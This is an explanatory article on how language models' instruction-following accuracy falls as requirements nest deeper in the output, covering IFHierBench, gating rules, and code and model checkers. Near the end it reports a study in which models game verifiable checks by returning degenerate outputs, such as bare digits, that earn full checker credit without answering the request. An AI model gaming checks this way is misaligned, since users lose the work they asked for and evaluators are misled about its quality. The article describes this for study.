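# Nested requirements in instructions: how language models' accuracy changes with depth, and why

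## What a nested requirement is and what "depth" can mean

Instruction following is a language model's ability to meet the demands in its prompt. Most prompts combine a main task, such as writing a news brief, with demands about the answer's length, its format, and the words it must contain or avoid. Often the writer of the prompt sets a structure for the whole answer, then a rule for one part of that structure, and sometimes another rule for a part of that part. These inner rules are nested requirements. A model can complete the main task and follow the outer structure but still break the inner rules.

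Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, a set of test prompts built to measure this problem, work through a small example. A model receives an article and has to write a news brief from it. The answer must be a JSON object, which is a text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields. The object needs two fields, or keys, "headline" and "bullets". The headline must contain the words "report" and "policy" and run to at most 60 characters. The bullets must be a list of three items, each at most 15 words long. A response that meets all of this could look as follows:

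```
{
  "headline": "City report backs new bus policy",
  "bullets": [
    "The council published the report on Monday.",
    "It recommends free bus travel for residents under 18.",
    "Councillors vote on the policy next month."
  ]
}
```

Another program often processes such an answer. If a news site has room for 60 characters above the story, a 75-character headline breaks the page layout, however good the rest of the brief is.

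A *requirement* is one checkable demand on a response; research papers usually write "constraint". The *headline task* is the main thing the prompt asks for, here the news brief itself (the name has nothing to do with the "headline" field). The requirements on the brief form a *requirement tree*, in which each one hangs under the requirement that creates the part it applies to:

- The whole response is a JSON object with the keys "headline" and "bullets" (depth 0).
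  - The headline contains "report" and "policy" (depth 1).
  - The headline has at most 60 characters (depth 1).
  - The bullets are a list of three items (depth 1).
    - Each item has at most 15 words (depth 2).

The *scope* of a requirement is the part of the response it applies to. For example, the scope of the 60-character limit is the headline. A scope that holds other scopes is a *container*. The JSON object is a container because it holds the headline and the list, and the list is a container because it holds three items. A requirement with nothing below it, such as the 15-word limit, is a *leaf*. *Depth* is the number of containers between the whole response and a requirement. A requirement on the headline has depth 1 because the headline is inside the JSON object, and a requirement on a single bullet has depth 2 because the bullet is inside the list, which is inside the object.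 A prompt has the depth of its deepest requirement, so the news brief is a depth-2 prompt.

Requirements in a tree depend on one another, unlike items on a checklist. If the model leaves out the "bullets" key, the two requirements further down have nothing to apply to, because there is no list to count and there are no items to measure.

Depth says nothing about how hard a requirement is in itself. Mao and Chen print one sample prompt for each depth from 0 to 3, and all four happen to include a demand about upper or lower case. At depth 0 the model writes a poem about a cat, all in lowercase. At depth 1 it writes a rap in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and other formatting, and the section under the heading "Imagery" must be in capitals. The depth-2 prompt asks for a college recommendation as a JSON object. One field of that object must contain a Markdown heading, "Pros and Cons",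 and the section under that heading must be in capitals. At depth 3 the model writes a riddle as a JSON object that holds a second object, which holds a list of three entries, and the second entry must be in lowercase. Changing the case of some letters is about as easy as a requirement gets. Across the four prompts the main change is the route to the letters in question, along with the extra requirements that build the route. (The last prompt is also rather contrived. It files a list called "Sources" under "target_audience", in a riddle about a key, which few people would ask for.)

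Nesting doesn't require JSON either. Another of Mao and Chen's examples is a financial report in Markdown with three main sections. The "Executive Summary" section must have two subsections, and one of them, "Highlights", must be a single sentence that mentions "YoY" (year over year).

### Four meanings of "level"

Research on instruction following uses "level", "depth" and "hierarchy" for at least four different quantities, including nesting in the output, as just defined. Results about the other quantities may not apply to nesting.

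The simplest of the other meanings is a count of requirements. In *FollowBench* (2023), an early benchmark that adds requirements to an initial instruction one at a time, a "level n" instruction contains n requirements, from one to five. By that count, the news brief is at level 5, and so is a request for a poem in lowercase, without commas, under 100 words, with the word "whiskers" in it and a fixed closing phrase. All five of the poem's requirements apply to the whole response, so its depth is 0. A prompt can therefore have many requirements and no depth, but in practice count and depth tend to rise together, since every container in a tree exists only because some requirement called for it. A model that does worse on deeper prompts may be doing worse because they contain more requirements.

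"Depth" can also refer to nested conditions. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) sorts instructions by how their requirements combine. Requirements may all apply at once ("And"), belong to tasks done in sequence ("Chain"), or depend on a condition ("Selection"), and any of these can sit inside another. In one example, the model must judge the sentiment of a customer's comment. If the comment is negative, the model must work out the reason, and what it does next depends on whether the reason concerns the product. *Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "nested" for the same kind of structure in questions about videos. The conditions form a tree with exactly one valid path from the root to a leaf, which the model must find before it can answer.

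A tree of conditions, or *conditional nesting*, looks like a requirement tree on paper, but the model must follow only the one path that applies and ignore the rest, whereas in the news brief it must satisfy the headline rules and the bullet rules together. The answer at the end of that path may have no inner structure. Suppose the prompt had said to write the brief in the past tense if the article reports a vote and, if that vote was unanimous, to also begin with the word "Unanimously". The second condition lies inside the first, but the output is a plain paragraph of depth 0. A model can fail here because it misread the article, even if it has no trouble following formats. Real prompts can combine conditional nesting with nesting in the output, for instance when one branch asks for a paragraph and another for a JSON object.

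Rank of authority is a separate problem from nesting. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ManyIH-Bench, which tests whether models obey the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions, such as two rules on how to indent code, each tagged with its rank. The benchmark uses up to 12 ranks. Nested requirements do not conflict, and a model must follow all of them.

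### How often real prompts nest

Mao and Chen looked for nesting in existing software. They began with PromptSet, a 2024 collection of prompts from open-source applications on GitHub. From it they selected prompt templates, which are prompts with blanks that the application fills in each time it runs. They filtered these by project popularity and prompt length, and kept the 1,232 that contained at least one explicit demand on the output. GPT-5.4 then labelled the output formats in each template and arranged them as a tree, and the researchers reviewed by hand any new kind of format it proposed.

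Roughly half of the templates call for free text. The other 606 specify a format, most often labelled sections, JSON, a list or Markdown. Of these, 411 (67.8%) have at least one scope nested inside another.

| Depth of the declared format | Templates | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 195 | 32.2% |
| 1 | 255 | 42.1% |
| 2 | 131 | 21.6% |
| 3 or more | 25 | 4.1% |

So nesting is common when a developer asks for a format, and about a third of all 1,232 templates have some. Most of it is shallow. Depth 2, the structure of the news brief, is fairly common, but depth 3 is rare. Mao and Chen's own test has the same number of prompts at each depth from 0 to 3, so an average over it gives deep prompts far more weight than they have in the applications.

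Two other figures from the survey are consistent with layered specifications. Developers declared more than one format in 171 of the 606 templates, as in the college prompt, which asks for a Markdown heading inside a JSON field. Requirements on the output make up 46.4% of the text of an average template.

These numbers are approximate and could be too high or too low. Mao and Chen left out templates that make no demand on the output, so nesting must be rarer among prompts in general. They also give no error rate for the depth labels, which a language model assigned. But the collection dates from 2024, and by their account practice has since moved toward deeper prompts. Developers used to split a task into many small steps, each with a short prompt and one or two simple requirements, and connect the steps with ordinary code. Models now have more capacity and accept longer prompts, so they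 can handle the whole task in a single call, with the full specification in one prompt. If Mao and Chen are right about this change, a survey of applications written in 2026 would find more nesting, but nobody seems to have done one.

Developers' templates also differ from what people type into a chat window. Wen and colleagues drew 300 everyday instructions and 300 professional ones from a chat service with more than a million daily users, and counted by hand how the requirements in each instruction were combined. The everyday instructions were mostly simple, while the professional ones, from business and research users, included conditions and nested combinations. They count any combination inside another as "nested", including conditions, so their count cannot be added to Mao and Chen's.

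### Why flat tests missed the problem

For some years the standard test of instruction following, IFEval, could not have detected a failure at depth 2. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They wanted a measure that anyone could reproduce, without slow and costly human graders or a second language model whose judgments might be wrong. They therefore used only requirements that a short program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words" or a ban on commas. They chose 25 types of requirement and attached one to three of them to each base prompt, producing 541 prompts.

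Nearly all of the 25 types apply to the response as a whole. The closest to an exception is the type that sets the first word of a given paragraph. Another type requires the entire output to be JSON but sets no rule for the fields inside it. In one of the paper's sample prompts, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, give a name, a location and a year, and keep to a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, not whether the answer is true or includes the three labelled parts.

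On the news brief, checks of this kind can pass a wrong response or reject a correct one. Suppose the model had written the headline "City backs free buses for under-18s" and left the bullets as they were. The headline would break its keyword rule, but a program that searches the whole response would still pass it, because "report" and "policy" occur in the bullets. Applying the 60-character limit to the whole response would reject every brief with three proper bullets, including the correct one. Mao and Chen describe the first kind of error using their financial report, where a flat check for "YoY" in "Highlights" passes any response that contains those letters, even one with no executive summary.

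Later tests covered a wider range of requirements but mostly kept the flat design. IFBench, a 2025 successor to IFEval, uses types of requirement that IFEval lacks, so that models cannot do well through familiarity alone. But as *LIFT* (2026) points out, both tests check every requirement against the entire response, and neither score reflects whether the model did the main task. The evaluation by Wen and colleagues is a partial exception. It respects scope by first extracting the segment of the response that each question concerns, though they did not set out to vary how deep in the output a requirement lies.

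Models now have little room left to improve on IFEval. In 2023, GPT-4 met every requirement on 76.9% of its prompts. In Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement, from February 2026, six leading models score between 90.9 and 94.8, with GPT-5.2 the highest. Small models do almost as well. The Qwen team lists 89.8 for a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. *ComplexIF* (2026) describes frontier models as near perfect on the test.

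Nesting does not explain the whole gap between these scores and everyday experience. The six models in the Alibaba table score between 58.0 and 76.5 on IFBench, which is just as flat as IFEval, so unfamiliar requirements alone can lower scores by a wide margin. The flat tests don't show whether a requirement that a model can meet for a whole response becomes harder to meet inside a field of a list within an object. Mao and Chen's results suggest that it does. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models they tested, met every requirement on 53.7% of their prompts.

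## How a response is scored against a tree of requirements

GPT-5.5's score of 53.7% depends on the scoring rules as well as the model. A checker for nested requirements first parses the response into a structure of named parts. For each requirement, it then extracts the part that the requirement applies to, tests that part, and passes the result up the tree.

Mao and Chen present the checker for the news brief as a few lines of Python. The first line reads the whole response as JSON, and the next checks that the object has the keys "headline" and "bullets". The program then takes only the text under "headline" and checks that it contains "report" and "policy" and has at most 60 characters. For the list under "bullets", it counts the items and the words in each item. The list passes only if all its items pass, and the object passes only if the headline and the list both pass.

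A flat checker doesn't cut the response into sections before testing it, so it passes any financial report with "YoY" somewhere in the text. The tree checker first looks for the heading "Executive Summary" and then for "Highlights" beneath it. If it doesn't find both, it has no text to test for "YoY", and the requirement fails.

Small choices in the tests can decide real cases. The printed keyword test searches for an exact run of lowercase letters. It would accept "City reporters meet policymakers", which contains neither word on its own, and reject "Report backs new bus policy" because of the capital R. (The released checkers may be more careful than the printed lines.)

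### How IFHierBench builds its prompts and checkers

IFHierBench has 600 prompts, 150 at each depth. Mao and Chen generate each prompt and its checker from the same tree, so that the checker tests what the prompt asks for.

The process starts with a seed prompt from IFEval, in the running example a request for a news brief of no more than 80 words about an article. GPT-5.4 removes the requirements, here the word limit, leaving only the task and the article. It also generates words that suit the task, for later use as keywords, JSON keys and headings, and identifies which formats would be natural. For example, a JSON object is reasonable for a news brief but not for an email. Mao and Chen checked a tenth of each step's output by hand and found more than 90% of it accurate.

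A program then grows the tree depth-first, finishing each branch before it starts the next. At each scope it picks a shape: plain text, a JSON object, a list, a Markdown document or a labelled section. It adds requirements on that shape, such as the keys of an object or the length of a list. At the maximum depth it allows only plain text, because a container there would be empty. Next it draws requirements on the text inside each scope. The benchmark has 35 types of requirement, 10 for structure and 25 for content.

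Random draws can produce impossible prompts, so the program uses a table of conflicts to avoid requiring the same text to be in both all capitals and all lowercase. It also never requires and forbids the same word. Length limits must be feasible too. The headline must contain "report" and "policy", two six-letter words that need a space between them, so its length can range from 13 characters to the limit of 60. The program also keeps the limits in plausible proportion to one another (3 to 40 words per sentence, for example, and 3 to 8 characters per word) and discards any draw in which a minimum exceeds its maximum.

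Finally, the program turns the tree into text. Each type of requirement has a few template sentences with a blank for the place the requirement applies to, such as "item 1 of bullets". The program usually merges sentences about the same scope, so the two headline rules become one sentence. It also gives each node of the tree the hand-written test for its type.

This method makes it easy to produce and score large numbers of prompts, but they don't read like prompts that people write. Mao and Chen concede that the phrasing is more uniform than in natural prompts. The random draws also produce oddities, such as the list of "Sources" in the riddle about a key.

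### Two rates and a gate

From the individual passes and failures, Mao and Chen compute two rates, following IFEval. Suppose a test has *N* prompts. Prompt *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* requirements, and the response to it meets *k<sub>i</sub>* of them. The all-pass rate is the share of prompts on which the response meets every requirement:

$$\text{all-pass rate} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } k_i = n_i}{N}$$

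A prompt counts only if the two numbers are equal, so a single failure reduces its contribution to zero. The per-requirement rate is the share of all requirements, across all prompts, that the responses meet:

$$\text{per-requirement rate} = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_N}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_N}$$

Over a whole test, a model's per-requirement rate can be lower than its all-pass rate, because the per-requirement rate gives more weight to prompts with more requirements. If a model meets the only requirement of one prompt and misses all nine of another, its all-pass rate is 50% and its per-requirement rate is 10%. This can't happen within a single response, where the share of requirements met is always at least as high as the all-pass mark. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the seven models on IFHierBench, has a lower per-requirement rate than all-pass rate overall, but not at any single depth.

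Both formulas use a mark for every requirement, including those on parts that the response doesn't have. IFHierBench marks these by *gating*, which means that if the checker cannot find a part of the response, the requirements on that part and everything below it fail. Mao and Chen blame missing containers for Gemini's low per-requirement rate, an explanation that works only if these requirements count as failures. In one passage, however, they call them "not applicable", which might suggest that they are left out of the count. Gating depends on whether the checker can find the part, so a headline that is too long doesn't affect the marks for the bullets.

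Consider a faulty response to the news brief:

```
{
  "headline": "City backs free buses for under-18s",
  "points": [
    "The council published the report on Monday.",
    "It recommends free bus travel for residents under 18.",
    "Councillors vote on the policy next month."
  ]
}
```

The model made two mistakes. The headline contains neither keyword, and the list is named "points" where the prompt asked for "bullets". The table compares the tree checker with a generous flat checker, which counts a requirement on the headline or the bullets as met if any part of the response meets it.

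| Requirement | Flat checker | Tree checker with gating |
|---|---|---|
| JSON object with keys "headline" and "bullets" | fail | fail |
| Headline contains "report" and "policy" | pass | fail |
| Headline has at most 60 characters | pass | pass |
| Bullets are a list of three items | pass | fail |
| Each item has at most 15 words | pass | fail |
| Requirements met | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

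The all-pass mark is 0 with either checker, so the same response scores 80%, 20% or 0%, depending on the method. The flat checker is clearly wrong about the keywords, which it found in the list. The last two rows are more debatable, because the response does contain three short bullets. An editor who read "points" as "bullets" would credit the model with three of the five requirements, but a program that looks up "bullets" would find nothing.

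The per-requirement rate also depends on what counts as one requirement. If the 15-word limit counted once for each bullet, the tree checker's result would be 1 of 7, or 14%. Mao and Chen don't specify whether they count a container's own pass or fail. If they do, one overlong bullet in an otherwise correct brief produces three failures, one each for the bullet, the list and the object.

### When the outermost layer fails

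If the correct brief from the previous section had a comma after its last bullet, the parser would stop with an error, because JSON doesn't allow a comma there. The checker couldn't reach the headline or the list, so all five requirements would fail. The response would score 0%, lower than the brief with two real mistakes, even though its wording is faultless.

This may be the right score for a developer. If the next program uses the same strict parser, it will crash on the stray comma, and readers will see no brief. But the score is misleading as a measure of what the model can do, because the checker recorded a failure on the 15-word limit even though the model kept to it.

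Gating matters for any claim about depth because a deeper requirement has more gates above it. Suppose a model produces each container correctly 90% of the time and, once the right part exists, meets a requirement on it 95% of the time at any depth. If these events are independent, the gated rate for requirements at depth *d* is 0.95 × 0.9<sup>*d*</sup>, which gives 95% at depth 0, 86% at depth 1, 77% at depth 2 and 69% at depth 3. The rate falls by 26 points even though the inner requirements are no harder. A decline in a gated rate can therefore come from incorrect containers, harder requirements or both, and the rates that Mao and Chen report for each depth do not separate the two causes.

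Flat tests can have the same problem if they have to extract the answer before scoring it. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve requirements, all of which applied to the whole response. The checkers look for the answer between two markers. If the markers are missing, they score the whole text, including any reasoning the model wrote out first, and most requirements fail together. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the markers in only 73% of its responses, and its per-requirement rate and all-pass rate were both 22.4%. Llama 3.1 405B always used them, and its rates were 46.4% and 12.4%. Vasileva attributes DeepSeek's matching rates to the failed extractions, rather than to the model rarely missing just one requirement.

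### Other ways to score requirements that depend on one another

Gating by location is one of several possible rules. An older one covers tasks and conditions as well as parts of the output. For ComplexBench, their 2024 benchmark, Wen and colleagues wrote 5,306 yes-or-no questions about 1,150 instructions and recorded which questions depend on which. If *r<sub>q</sub>* is the answer to question *q* taken by itself (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Dep(*q*) is the set of questions it depends on, the final mark is

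$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p\in \mathrm{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a question gets its mark only if the answers to it and all its prerequisites are yes. The score is the sum of these marks divided by the number of questions.

This dependency rule takes effect more often than the one in IFHierBench, because it requires the earlier requirement to be met, while IFHierBench requires only that the response leave something to test. One instruction from Wen and colleagues asks for the year in which the *Mona Lisa* was painted, then for the background, then for the painting's impact. Under the rule for sequences, a wrong year also fails the questions about the background and the impact, however good those passages are. Even so, the rule brought the scores somewhat closer to human opinion. When people compared 500 pairs of responses, the scores agreed with them on 61.4% of the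 pairs with the dependency rule and 57.4% without it, a difference of 20 pairs.

Researchers can also report results with and without the gate. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this for DevAI, a set of 55 small programming jobs with 365 requirements. In one job, a program must hide text in images. The first requirement is a working script, the second is images of the right size in the right folder, and the third is images that hide the word "FUTURE". Each depends on the one before. Three human experts marked the work of three coding agents, all running on GPT-4o.

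| Agent | Requirements met, prerequisites ignored | Requirements met, prerequisites counted | Whole jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 6.6% | 0% |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 29.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

These agents are far behind current ones, but the gaps between the columns show how much the scoring rule can matter. Counting prerequisites lowered each agent's score by 14 to 16 points, which was about a third of the score for GPT-Pilot and OpenHands and 70% for MetaGPT. The ranking stayed the same, but MetaGPT went from half the others' scores to less than a quarter. A similar pair of figures for nested output would show how much of a decline is due to gating. To get the ungated figure, a checker would have to be lenient enough to recognize "points" as the bullets.

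*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses almost no gates. In this test, AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors wrote a tree of grading items, with 8,316 pass-or-fail leaves across the 20 trees. Each parent's score is the average of its children's scores, using weights that people set by hand according to importance. A failed leaf therefore lowers the total score only by its own weight, which is the product of the weights on the path from the root down to it. Starace and colleagues wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve, and an all-pass rate on a tree with hundreds of leaves would stay at zero for a long time. The one gate they kept applies to submissions that lack the script for rerunning their experiments, which score zero on every leaf about running the code or matching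 the results.

A parent in a PaperBench tree summarizes its children ("the core contributions have been reproduced"), so it is met whenever they are. In a requirement tree, a container has to exist before its children can be tested. Plain averaging suits PaperBench's trees better than requirement trees.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of AI agents that search the web, uses a compromise. Its trees have 50 nodes on average and up to 603, and some nodes are marked as critical. If any critical child of a node falls short, the node scores 0. Otherwise the node's score is the average of its non-critical children's scores, or 1 if it has none. Some nodes are also sequential, so a failure at one step fails the later steps too. For example, if the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the address. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a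 test of agents that edit PowerPoint slides, relaxes the rule for critical items so that failing one doesn't remove all credit.

The choice of rule changes the score even for a simple fault. Suppose a news brief's only fault is a headline of 75 characters. The per-requirement score is 80%, since the brief meets four of its five requirements. Under PaperBench's averaging, with equal weights for the keys, the headline and the bullets, and equal weights within each, the score is 83%. Under the rule in *Mind2Web 2* it could be 50%, if the keys and both headline rules are critical and the headline and bullets themselves are not. The all-pass score is 0. Each figure is correct under its own rule, so a model's scores on two benchmarks can't be compared if the benchmarks use different rules.

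### Code checkers and model judges

Mao and Chen use code to decide whether every leaf passes. The main alternative is a model judge, a language model that reads the response and decides whether it meets a requirement.

Code is better than a language model at counting and matching. Wen and colleagues compared both methods with human verdicts. On questions that a rule can settle, such as length or keywords, code matched the human verdict 95.4% of the time and GPT-4 did so 82.0% of the time. Those questions made up only 17% of the total. The rest concerned matters such as tone or helpfulness, which no simple rule can settle, and GPT-4 matched the human verdict on 86.3% of them. *VerIF* (2025), which used a different model as the judge, also reports that code did better on length and keywords while the model did better on style and content.

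Wen and colleagues also used a model and code together. The model finds the passage that a question is about, and the code then measures it. This method can check a rule about, say, the second reason in a free-flowing argument, which no parser could locate. However, the model can fail at its step in ways that are hard to predict. IFHierBench avoids this problem by using only formats that a program can parse.

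Code checkers make mistakes too, and they tend to repeat them. Vasileva audited all 55,962 failures that the code reported in an earlier version of her test. In 5,733 cases, about one in ten, the verdict was wrong or debatable. The most common cause was a note that the model had added to its answer. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j", as the prompt demanded, and then break the rule by adding that it had avoided the letter "j". Vasileva introduced the answer markers described above to fix this problem. In the final version of the test, a checker for logic puzzles misread responses that contained more than one JSON object, which produced 1,051 false failures. Vasileva corrected this before the final analysis, which raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on those puzzles from 15% to 59%.

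Carefully built checkers can do much better. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), another test of many requirements at once, 18 of 19 audited checkers agreed completely with human labels. However, each checker was audited on only 15 to 31 responses, and this level of agreement was reached only after one checker was fixed because it had treated a line of formatting as a title.

Model judges have the opposite weakness and are more likely to miss a failure that a program would catch. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives judges a response and a list of its requirements, and asks for a "yes", "partial" or "no" on each. One item asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response breaks this rule by ending with "a lone tree". The correct answer is "yes" for 555 of the 653 requirements, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time. The judges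 were less reliable on the rarer "partial" and "no" cases, which matter most for finding failures. The more accurate judges were not always the more consistent ones.

Vasileva raises a more basic objection. If models lose track of requirements when there are many, a model judge may too, and its scores will be least reliable on long lists, where they matter most. This is a good argument against giving a judge the whole list at once, but a weaker one against asking it one narrow question at a time. In *Mind2Web 2*, each task has its own grading program, which splits the answer into small claims for a model to verify. A language model drafts these programs, and people check and refine them. Human evaluators found the finished graders correct 99% of the time.

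Splitting up the work costs money. Starace and colleagues estimate that grading one submission with a model costs $66, which is still much cheaper than paying an expert for tens of hours. Their judge scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed passes and false passes lower the score, and its verdicts can change between runs. Human verdicts are also imperfect, since the experts who marked DevAI disagreed with one another on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements before discussing them.

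Gating can enlarge a checker's errors, whether the checker is code or a model. An error on a leaf affects one mark, but an error on a container affects every mark below it. Zhuge and colleagues saw such an effect when they compared a plain model judge with human experts. For MetaGPT, the judge overstated the share of requirements met by 6.6 points when the scoring ignored prerequisites and by 11.2 points when it counted them. In a benchmark of nested output, the JSON parser is therefore the code most worth auditing.

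The largest gap in the code checkers is the headline task itself. The tests printed for the news brief would give full marks to this response:

```
{"headline": "report policy", "bullets": ["a", "b", "c"]}
```

The response has the right keys, a 13-character headline with both keywords, and three very short bullets, but it isn't a news brief. Mao and Chen's tree has no node that checks whether the response does the task, whereas the questions in ComplexBench often check this.

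Strong models do produce answers like this. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) took prompts from IFBench and had three model judges rate each response from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the underlying request. For one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. That response scored 2.00 with the judges but received full credit from the code checker. Across the models they tested, those with higher scores for meeting requirements tended to answer the request less well. An all-pass rate from code alone can therefore overstate how often a model delivers what the user wanted, even though strict parsing and gating lower that rate.

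## What the main test of nesting depth found

Mao and Chen ran seven models on the 600 prompts of IFHierBench. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above the rest, and all seven did much better on flat prompts than on nested ones. The table gives the all-pass rates. The last column is the depth-3 rate divided by the depth-0 rate.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | All prompts | Share kept at depth 3 |
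|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 53.7% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 42.8% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 33.2% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 19.8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 15.5% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 3% |

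Every model's all-pass rate drops most at the first level of nesting. It falls by 37 to 53 points from depth 0 to depth 1, and by no more than 24 points at any later step. Mao and Chen suspect this is because training data contain few nested prompts. The early drop matters in practice because depth 1 was the most common depth in their survey of developers' templates.

The share of its depth 0 accuracy that a model keeps at depth 3 is a fairer measure of decline than the number of points it loses. GPT-5.5 keeps about 15 times as large a share as Qwen 3.6 35B does. Qwen loses the fewest points, 47 compared with GPT-5.5's 51, but it starts from 48.7%, so it has little left to lose after depth 1.

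The models' accuracy also drops at different depths. At depth 1, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash keep between 51% and 57% of their depth-0 rates, and Gemini is only four points behind Claude. The other four models keep between 6% and 16%, so most of their decline happens in this first step. Gemini falls away from Claude and GPT-5.5 at depth 2, where it keeps 37% of its depth-1 rate, compared with 67% for Claude and 88% for GPT-5.5.

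Some of the smaller differences may be chance. With 150 prompts at each depth, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. GPT-5.5's losses of 6 points between depths 1 and 2 and 8 points between depths 2 and 3 could each be noise, though the combined loss of 14 points probably isn't. The four weakest models each got only between two and six prompts right at depth 3, and Gemma's apparent recovery from 2.0% to 4.0% is a difference of three prompts.

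### Where the losses occur

At least for the two strongest models, the per-requirement rates don't fit well with the idea that failures on inner rules explain these figures. In such a failure, the model produces the JSON object and its keys but breaks the word limit three levels down.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | All requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.2% | 59.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% | 65.3% |
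| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 7.9% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.3% | 45.1% | 29.0% | 23.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.0% | 42.4% | 35.7% | 31.4% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 66.5% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 13.9% | 22.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.7% | 28.2% | 22.7% | 35.1% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.5's rate falls by 35 points at depth 1 and then stops falling, and Claude's does much the same. Both models seem to have one large drop as soon as the output has any structure, with no clear further drop per level. If each extra level added another container that might fail, their rates should keep dropping, as they did in the earlier worked example. The rates of four of the other models do keep declining, and Kimi K2.5's declines and then recovers.

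"Depth" in this table means the depth of the prompt. A depth-3 prompt also has requirements at depths 0, 1 and 2, so 66.9% is not GPT-5.5's rate on requirements three levels down. If the outer requirements in deep prompts are easy, such as including a certain key, they could hide a decline in accuracy on the inner ones.

Mao and Chen's results by type of requirement give a better idea of where the losses occur. They ranked every type by its pass rate over all seven models combined. These are the five hardest:

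| Type of requirement | All seven, pooled | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 3.6 35B | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 53.5% | 90.1% | 68.2% | 77.8% | 32.3% | 28.5% | 24.1% | 29.8% |
| Number of words | 67.3% | 96.7% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 46.7% | 37.0% | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| First word of a given paragraph | 73.2% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 82.1% | 65.5% | 58.2% | 30.7% | 40.4% |
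| Value from a fixed list | 75.6% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 47.1% | 71.4% | 77.8% |
| Number of sentences | 81.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 85.8% | 70.8% | 62.0% | 66.9% | 68.6% |

Four of the five involve counting. The paragraph rule does too, since it requires an exact number of paragraphs. Counting requirements also separate the models most sharply. On length in characters, the three leading models pass at least 68% of the time and the other four at most 32%.

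These pass rates by type can't come from the same count as the rates by depth. Averaged over the seven models, the per-requirement pass rate for the whole test is 39.7%, but even requirements of the hardest type pass 53.5% of the time, and an average can't be lower than the lowest figure in it. The most likely explanation is that the results by type leave out requirements on parts that the checker couldn't find, the ones Mao and Chen call "not applicable", while the results by depth count them as failures.

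The pooled figures support the same conclusion. All seven models answered the same prompts, so if every requirement counted, the pooled rate for length in characters would be the average of the seven models' rates, 50.1%, but the published figure is 53.5%. The pooled rate would be higher if the stronger models had more weight in it because they produced more parts that the checker could test.

If this is right, most of GPT-5.5's failures began with a missing or unreadable container. On the hardest types of requirement, it passed between 82% and 98% when the checker had something to test, but it passed only 65.3% of all requirements. If its rates on the other 30 types are in the same range, the checker had nothing to test for between a fifth and a third of all requirements. Those cases would make up at least 59%, and perhaps nearly all, of its failures. This is an inference from published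 percentages, and a count of missing containers would settle it. It suggests that GPT-5.5, the strongest model, mostly follows the inner rules when the structure around them is there and fails mainly because that structure is missing or broken, which is close to the opposite of the natural reading.

Many of the four weaker models' containers must also be missing, but even when these models produced a part that the checker could find, they usually got its length in characters wrong.

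The figures for values from a fixed list are less reliable than the rest because they may be based on only 17 cases. The rates of 82.4%, 88.2% and 47.1% match 14, 15 and 8 passes out of 17, so GPT-5.5's one weak result may reflect just three failures.

### How a container goes wrong

IFHierBench's depth-0 prompts ask for plain text, which the checker can test directly. From depth 1 on, the checker first has to find a named part inside JSON, Markdown, a list or labelled sections. The big drop in accuracy at depth 1 therefore reflects both the nesting of the prompt and the new need for a response that the checker can parse.

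Unbalanced brackets probably don't explain why so many responses fail at this point. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of failures to keep track of where a Markdown block begins and ends, used JSON as a comparison. Every model's JSON parsed 100% of the time at every depth tested, including five or more levels of braces. The models had much more trouble with Python text between triple quotation marks, where the opening and closing marks look the same.

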